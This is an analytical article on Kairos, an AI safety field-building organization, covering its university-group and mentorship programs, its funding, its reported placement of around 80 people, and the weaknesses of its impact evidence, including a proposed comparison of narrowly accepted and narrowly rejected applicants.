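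Funding for the groups has clearly increased. By autumn 2025, Kairos had reported a little over $1.4 million in total grants to groups. It now has $9.5 million to support them over two years, or about $47,500 per group per year if divided equally among 100 groups. Groups may not receive all of the new money directly, because Kairos is also considering hiring full-time organizers and opening residencies.

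### Looking for founders

Pathfinder can only help students who apply. A student at a university without a group must first learn about AI safety some other way, find out that support exists, and decide to start one. In July 2026, Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative to find people who might found a group but wouldn't get that far without help. Kairos doesn't have the capacity to search for these people systematically, so it funds the project.

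The AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. The top 30 universities that lack a group have about 200,000 students in total. The initiative's list of 36 priority schools includes Duke, New York University and Johns Hopkins, along with small liberal arts colleges such as Pomona and Swarthmore.

The team searches LinkedIn, Reddit, online forums and chat communities for suitable students, and asks people for referrals. It then holds a 20-minute call with each candidate to judge their commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. If a candidate seems promising, the team helps them find co-founders, builds a website with them, plans the first semester and sets a deadline for applying to Pathfinder. For the most promising groups, team members or volunteers from other schools may do some of the organizing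 during the first fall.

This approach assumes that capable founders exist at these schools and that a little help would be enough to get them started. Penn, one of the priority schools, provides some early evidence for this. Its two new organizers, both sophomores, have entered Pathfinder, and one of them thanked Rodskog and the initiative for pushing them to begin. But Penn already had an active effective altruism group, a research center for trustworthy AI and the remains of an earlier AI safety group. People at effective altruism conferences had also urged that student to start a group. It will be harder to find a founder at a school with none of these advantages, and a student who needed persuading may be quicker to give up.

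Kairos also wants to do more for existing groups. It plans to support more student-run events, set up residencies where organizers can learn from and help other groups, and fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups. A new head of groups will decide which of these ideas to pursue first.

Kairos runs in-person workshops called OASIS for leading organizers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Constellation ran the first one in Berkeley in February 2023 to help organizers plan their semester. At OASIS 3.0 in August 2024, about 15 organizers joined a structured discussion and voted on the claims in the 2024 guide. Later workshops had speakers from organizations such as Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Georgia Tech's organizers have used OASIS to find speakers for their own events.

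Kairos also aims to help organizers move into full-time AI safety work, which may make their groups less stable. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Generalist, Groups* lists this help among the duties of a new Kairos employee. Such a move is a success for the field, but the group has to replace an experienced leader. Parv, who co-wrote Georgia Tech's lessons from 2024–25, is now chief of staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Georgia Tech's group has a ten-member board, according to Georgia Tech, so it can cope with losing a leader far more easily than a group with one organizer. Yixiong and Parv advise groups to write down their contacts and routines before anyone leaves.

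### Relying on one supporter

Kairos says it now provides most of the support that AI safety groups get. Organizers therefore don't have to apply separately for mentoring and money, and their mentors can help them plan how to spend the money. But an organizer whom Kairos rejects can miss out on both mentoring and money. Before July 2025, an organizer whom Open Philanthropy turned down might still have got a mentor through FSP.

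The merger did less to concentrate funding. Open Philanthropy was already a major funder of the groups, and under its new name it now funds Kairos. The merger instead changed who makes decisions about individual groups.

A shared set of mentors and articles could also make groups more alike. The organizers behind the 2024 guide considered writing it jointly, but first wrote up each university's experience separately so that they would not repeat one another's views. They were also very confident that a program's success depends heavily on the school. Pathfinder's mentors can adapt their advice to a campus, but groups will have fewer independent ideas to compare if most organizers learn from the same people.

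Kairos also influences organizers' careers. Its support grant form asks for permission to share applicants' data with organizations recruiting for jobs or programs. Applicants can refuse, and Kairos promises that refusing won't affect its decision. Even so, an organizer who falls out with Kairos may worry about losing a useful recommendation as well as a grant.

That makes organizers' public praise harder to interpret. On Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* website, a participant from Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil writes that their group probably wouldn't exist without the program, and a Durham student praises the personal feedback on new ideas. Kairos chose these testimonials, and some date from FSP, before it handled the groups' funding.

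In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group argues that paying student organizers may be harmful and that retreats can be manipulative. The argument rests mostly on experience at Columbia, and Pathfinder offers stipends only to some graduate students. But these concerns become more relevant to Kairos as it adds paid regional organizers, residencies and more in-person events.

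Groups also get some help from elsewhere. *AI Safety Collab 2025* offered local organizers a shared eight-week course with publicity materials and coordination, and Georgia Tech's group got a free conference room from its university. Neither replaces a general budget. Kairos's current funding lasts two years, and if it shrinks after that, many groups could lose their money and mentors at the same time.

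## What the reported results show

Kairos can count the people who take part in its programs and, with some work, find out which of them later got jobs in AI safety. It can't observe what they would have done without the programs, so its claims about its effect rest on indirect evidence.

### People trained and jobs found

In September 2026, Kairos said it had trained more than 1,200 people in just over two years through SPAR, Pathfinder, the Generator Residency and the Global Challenges Project. SPAR's Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 rounds make up about 60% of that total. People who joined more than one round or program may be counted more than once.

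An older total isn't quite consistent with these figures. In late 2025, Kairos said SPAR had supported over 800 people and Pathfinder over 120 organizers. Adding the Spring 2026 mentees brings the sum to more than 1,300, not counting people from the workshops or the residency. The 800 probably included mentees from the rounds that student groups ran before Kairos took over SPAR.

The best evidence on what participants did next comes from a "shallow retrospective" that Kairos described in its funding announcement. Kairos went through all its past program data and had an AI agent search for participants who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked by hand that each person had the job and that Kairos considers the employer mission-aligned. They found around 80 people.

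Kairos calls this a conservative estimate, and the method supports that. The manual check removes people the agent wrongly included but can't recover anyone the agent missed, such as a person with no public profile. The count also leaves out independent researchers, people who work on AI safety part-time, and anyone whose employer doesn't meet Kairos's standard.

The 80 people are about 7% of the 1,200 participants, but that isn't a success rate, because the other 93% didn't necessarily fail to get into the field. Many participants are still studying, and a mentee who finished in May 2026 had only a few months to find a job before the count. Others never wanted one, or joined SPAR to find out whether research suited them. If all 80 were among the roughly 500 people who took part before Fall 2025, they would be 16% of that group. Some surely took part later, so the group's true share is lower,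 but Kairos has not published the breakdown by round needed to calculate it.

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Zurek cites this figure but cautions that MATS may place people better than most fellowships do. MATS participants are also further along when they start and have had longer to find work, so the gap between 80% and 7% is very weak evidence of how well either program trains people.

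### How much credit Kairos can take

Kairos says it was the "primary mediator" of the path into AI safety for a very large fraction of the 80 people. It admits that this is harder to be sure of than the jobs themselves, but gives three reasons for believing it.

One argument for Kairos is that its programs serve people early in the path to AI safety work, when a little help might change a whole career. This is plausible for a student with no firm plans who attends a workshop. The argument is weaker for SPAR, whose mentees have often taken courses already and were chosen over several other applicants, and for Pathfinder, which requires organizers to know the main AI safety arguments before they apply.

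Kairos also points out that many of the 80 had done no other AI safety program. For them, that rules out other programs as the cause, but not books, friends or their own determination. It also doesn't show that they would have stopped if Kairos had turned them down, since a strong candidate might have joined another of the more than twenty research fellowships available.

The remaining evidence is surveys that participants fill in before and after a program. These can show that someone's plans changed, but not why. Interest in AI safety rose sharply in 2026, and many SPAR applicants said recent news had prompted their interest, so some participants would have become more committed over those months anyway. Kairos gave no survey results or response rates with the claim.

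Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of another research program for newcomers, shows how much the method matters. Arb looked at the careers of 101 people and judged that eight of them (7.9%) had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. In its survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, or 1.6% of 249 people if everyone who didn't respond is counted as unaffected. Arb preferred the 7.9% figure. It is close to Kairos's 7%, but Arb was estimating how many careers the camp changed, while Kairos was counting jobs.

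A program that changes someone's career may still add little to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. That could well be true of research jobs, which Kairos says have plenty of qualified applicants. A generalist who fills a job that would have stayed empty adds more. Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 are researchers and how many are generalists.

Kairos's internal comparisons are also rough. Explaining why Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, Topaz wrote that the project's workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that their impact was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. Taken literally, that means a workshop could have anywhere from a tenth to ten times SPAR's impact per participant.

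By late 2025, Kairos counted more than 50 publications from SPAR, including papers at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. The total doesn't separate conference papers from workshop papers or preprints, and some mentors would have done the research with other collaborators if SPAR hadn't existed.

### Are people getting to work faster?

When Kairos started, it worried that people early in their careers would take too long to become useful if transformative AI arrived soon. It estimated that its best participants needed one to three years, and considered moving much of its effort elsewhere. Kairos now estimates this "time-to-impact" at around five to nine months, which is one of its main reasons for expanding its work with university groups.

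The new figure covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, which it says might mean the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. In a SPAR round of 400 and a Pathfinder round of 65, that would be about 60 people in total. Kairos focuses on them because it thinks a few people account for most of the impact.

Selecting people this way could shorten the estimate even if nobody's career had sped up. If staff judge who is promising partly by what people do after the program, those who find work quickly are more likely to be selected. The top 10% may also have changed, since SPAR now chooses from a much larger pool and its best mentees may arrive with more experience and need less time.

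Recent rounds cause another problem, because participants who take longer to enter the field haven't done so yet. Suppose half of the people who will eventually enter take six months and the other half take two years. Anyone checking nine months after the program would see only the first half and conclude that the average is six months, when it is actually 15. To avoid this, Kairos would have to compare old and new rounds at the same point after the program, for example by asking what share of each had started work within nine months.

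People may still be moving into AI safety work faster than before. Kairos reports more people dropping out of university for this work or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain, and attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. If that is right, the cause is mostly news about AI, and Kairos deserves little of the credit. The finding would still support its strategy, since it bears on whether newcomers can be useful in time. But leaving university is only a step toward useful work, and Kairos has not said what someone must do to count as having an impact.

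### What a comparison group would add

Shortly after the funding announcement, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the results that 17 talent programs had published. The specialist used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the live page. Four of the 17 entries were SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project and Kairos as a whole, so the audit covered fewer than 17 independent organizations.

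None of the 17 programs had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. None had set its measures of success before a round began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Every program that discussed its counterfactual effect relied on participants' own opinions.

The audit describes Kairos's retrospective less carefully, as a look at around 80 people. Kairos searched the records of all its participants and found around 80 in jobs. The audit also covers only published evidence. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without releasing them, and he expected that it had done the same for other large grantees. If so, Coefficient Giving may know more about Kairos than the public does, but nobody outside can check its reasoning.

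The audit proposed comparing people who barely got into a program with people who barely missed. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the program. The main measure would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which is often visible on LinkedIn. Commenters suggested publishing the analysis plan in advance and having the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know who got in. Programs would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data this way.

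SPAR looks like a good candidate for comparing accepted applicants with those who were narrowly rejected, because it turns away thousands of people and tells them that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. But mentors choose separately, so there is no single cutoff, and applicants who narrowly miss out on different projects can't be ranked against each other. Mentors could rank their finalists before making offers, and Kairos could then compare the last person accepted with the first person rejected on the same project. This would work better for popular projects than for those with only a few applicants, where the first person rejected may be far weaker than the last person accepted.

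Someone who narrowly misses one project may also get into another, which makes the two groups more alike than they should be. Economists have a standard correction for this:

$$\text{effect of taking part}=\frac{Y_A-Y_R}{D_A-D_R}$$

Here *Y* is the share of each group working in AI safety after 18 months, and *D* is the share that took part in SPAR on any project. The subscripts stand for the people a mentor narrowly accepted (*A*) and narrowly rejected (*R*). Suppose 14% of the accepted group and 8% of the rejected group work in AI safety after 18 months, and that 95% of the accepted group and 25% of the rejected group took part in SPAR. The effect is then 6 points divided by 0.70, or about 9 percentage points. The correction assumes that a mentor's decision affects someone's career only by changing whether they take part in SPAR.

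Sample size is the other difficulty. Comparing one person on each side of the acceptance cutoff for each project gives 130 people per group in a round of 130 projects. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 300 per group to detect a rise from 7% to 14%, and about 1,350 to detect a rise from 7% to 10%. SPAR could reach 300 in three rounds, but would need more than ten to reach 1,350. Rejected applicants who join another project increase both required sample sizes. The audit suggested pooling data across programs, and noted that Talent Commons would already provide much of the infrastructure.

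Several replies questioned how useful the answer would be. Someone who had worked at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, wrote that a 15-person camp exists mainly for its best three participants, while this method measures the effect on the fifteenth. Kairos also believes that a few people matter most, so the same objection applies to SPAR. The audit's author answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program would have a smaller effect on them. That is a reasonable guess, but a study of borderline applicants can't confirm it.

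Kidd's doubts were more practical. He said that MATS aims to speed up people's progress as well as recruit them, that its best results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that its mentors are volunteers who would not accept mentees assigned at random. The last point counts against a randomized trial, which another commenter had suggested, but not against looking up what past applicants are doing now. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next round.

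### The funder's surveys

Coefficient Giving's public case for this kind of work starts from the argument that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may achieve more than by spending the same time on research. That holds only if people's careers are reasonably easy to influence. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), Asya Bergal of the funder's capacity-building team uses two surveys to argue that they are.

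In 2020 and 2023, the team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers. In one question, the team asked for the four most important influences, without suggesting any answers.

In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The most common answers among the 329 people were:

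| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

This is good evidence that university groups mattered to many people now in the field, and it supports the case for Pathfinder more than for Kairos's other programs. But the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before Kairos existed. Bergal notes that people in those years more often reached AI safety through effective altruism, so many of the 82 were probably thinking of effective altruism groups. SPAR began in 2023 and isn't among the listed influences.

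Bergal also warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and that respondents may have thought of some programs because the programs' funder was asking. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

The other main limit, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that nearly everyone surveyed had already entered the field or was close to it. The survey would look the same whether the 82 people came from groups with 1,000 members in total or 50,000. Measuring how often groups change members' careers requires following members from the start, including those who leave after two meetings. Some of the 82 might also have found another way into the field without their group.

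Bergal adds testimonials that describe such influences in more detail, and acknowledges that they are partly cherry-picked. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, thinks Harvard's AI safety group was "probably fairly counterfactual" and imagines being "more depressed and confused" without it. Bergal also writes of "massive amounts of evidence" that Kairos's mentorship program, university groups and workshops are effective. The published evidence supports this claim much better for groups and in-person events than for a part-time remote program like SPAR.

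### Could the training speed up AI companies?

All of this assumes that having more people work on AI safety is good. One commenter under Kairos's announcement feared that it might help AI companies move faster, and was not satisfied by the reply that safety is the more neglected side. The discussion under Bergal's post helps explain why.

One commenter there used invented numbers to make the neglect argument. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on safety, training 500 more of each improves the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. The commenter also thought an even split was far too pessimistic, citing a survey in which 49% of MATS alumni were working or interning on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities. Someone at MATS replied that longer-term career data showed a ratio of eight to one in favor of safety, which is less favorable than the survey but still far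 from even.

The critic of Kairos argued that even a program that trained only safety researchers could do harm. In the critic's example, progress requires one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. If companies have 9,000 capabilities researchers and 900 safety researchers, only 8,100 of the capabilities researchers can work at full speed. Training another 100 safety researchers improves the ratio from 10 to 1 to 9 to 1, but it also lets the companies move 11% faster. Pointing to a better ratio therefore doesn't answer the objection, because the ratio also improves in the case the critic is worried about.

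Bergal argues that AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons that field-building can do little to speed it up, but can greatly increase the small number of people working on catastrophic risks. Another commenter on Bergal's post had blamed earlier field-building for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal replied that without that movement, the world would be less aware of the risks and have less time to prepare.

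Bergal's first point is convincing if companies are short of chips or capabilities researchers, but less so if they are short of people who can make their models reliable. New safety researchers who test models for a government or work on regulation are also less likely to speed up a company than those who make its next product easier to release. Kairos could provide some evidence by publishing where its 80 people work, including how many have joined safety teams at AI companies.
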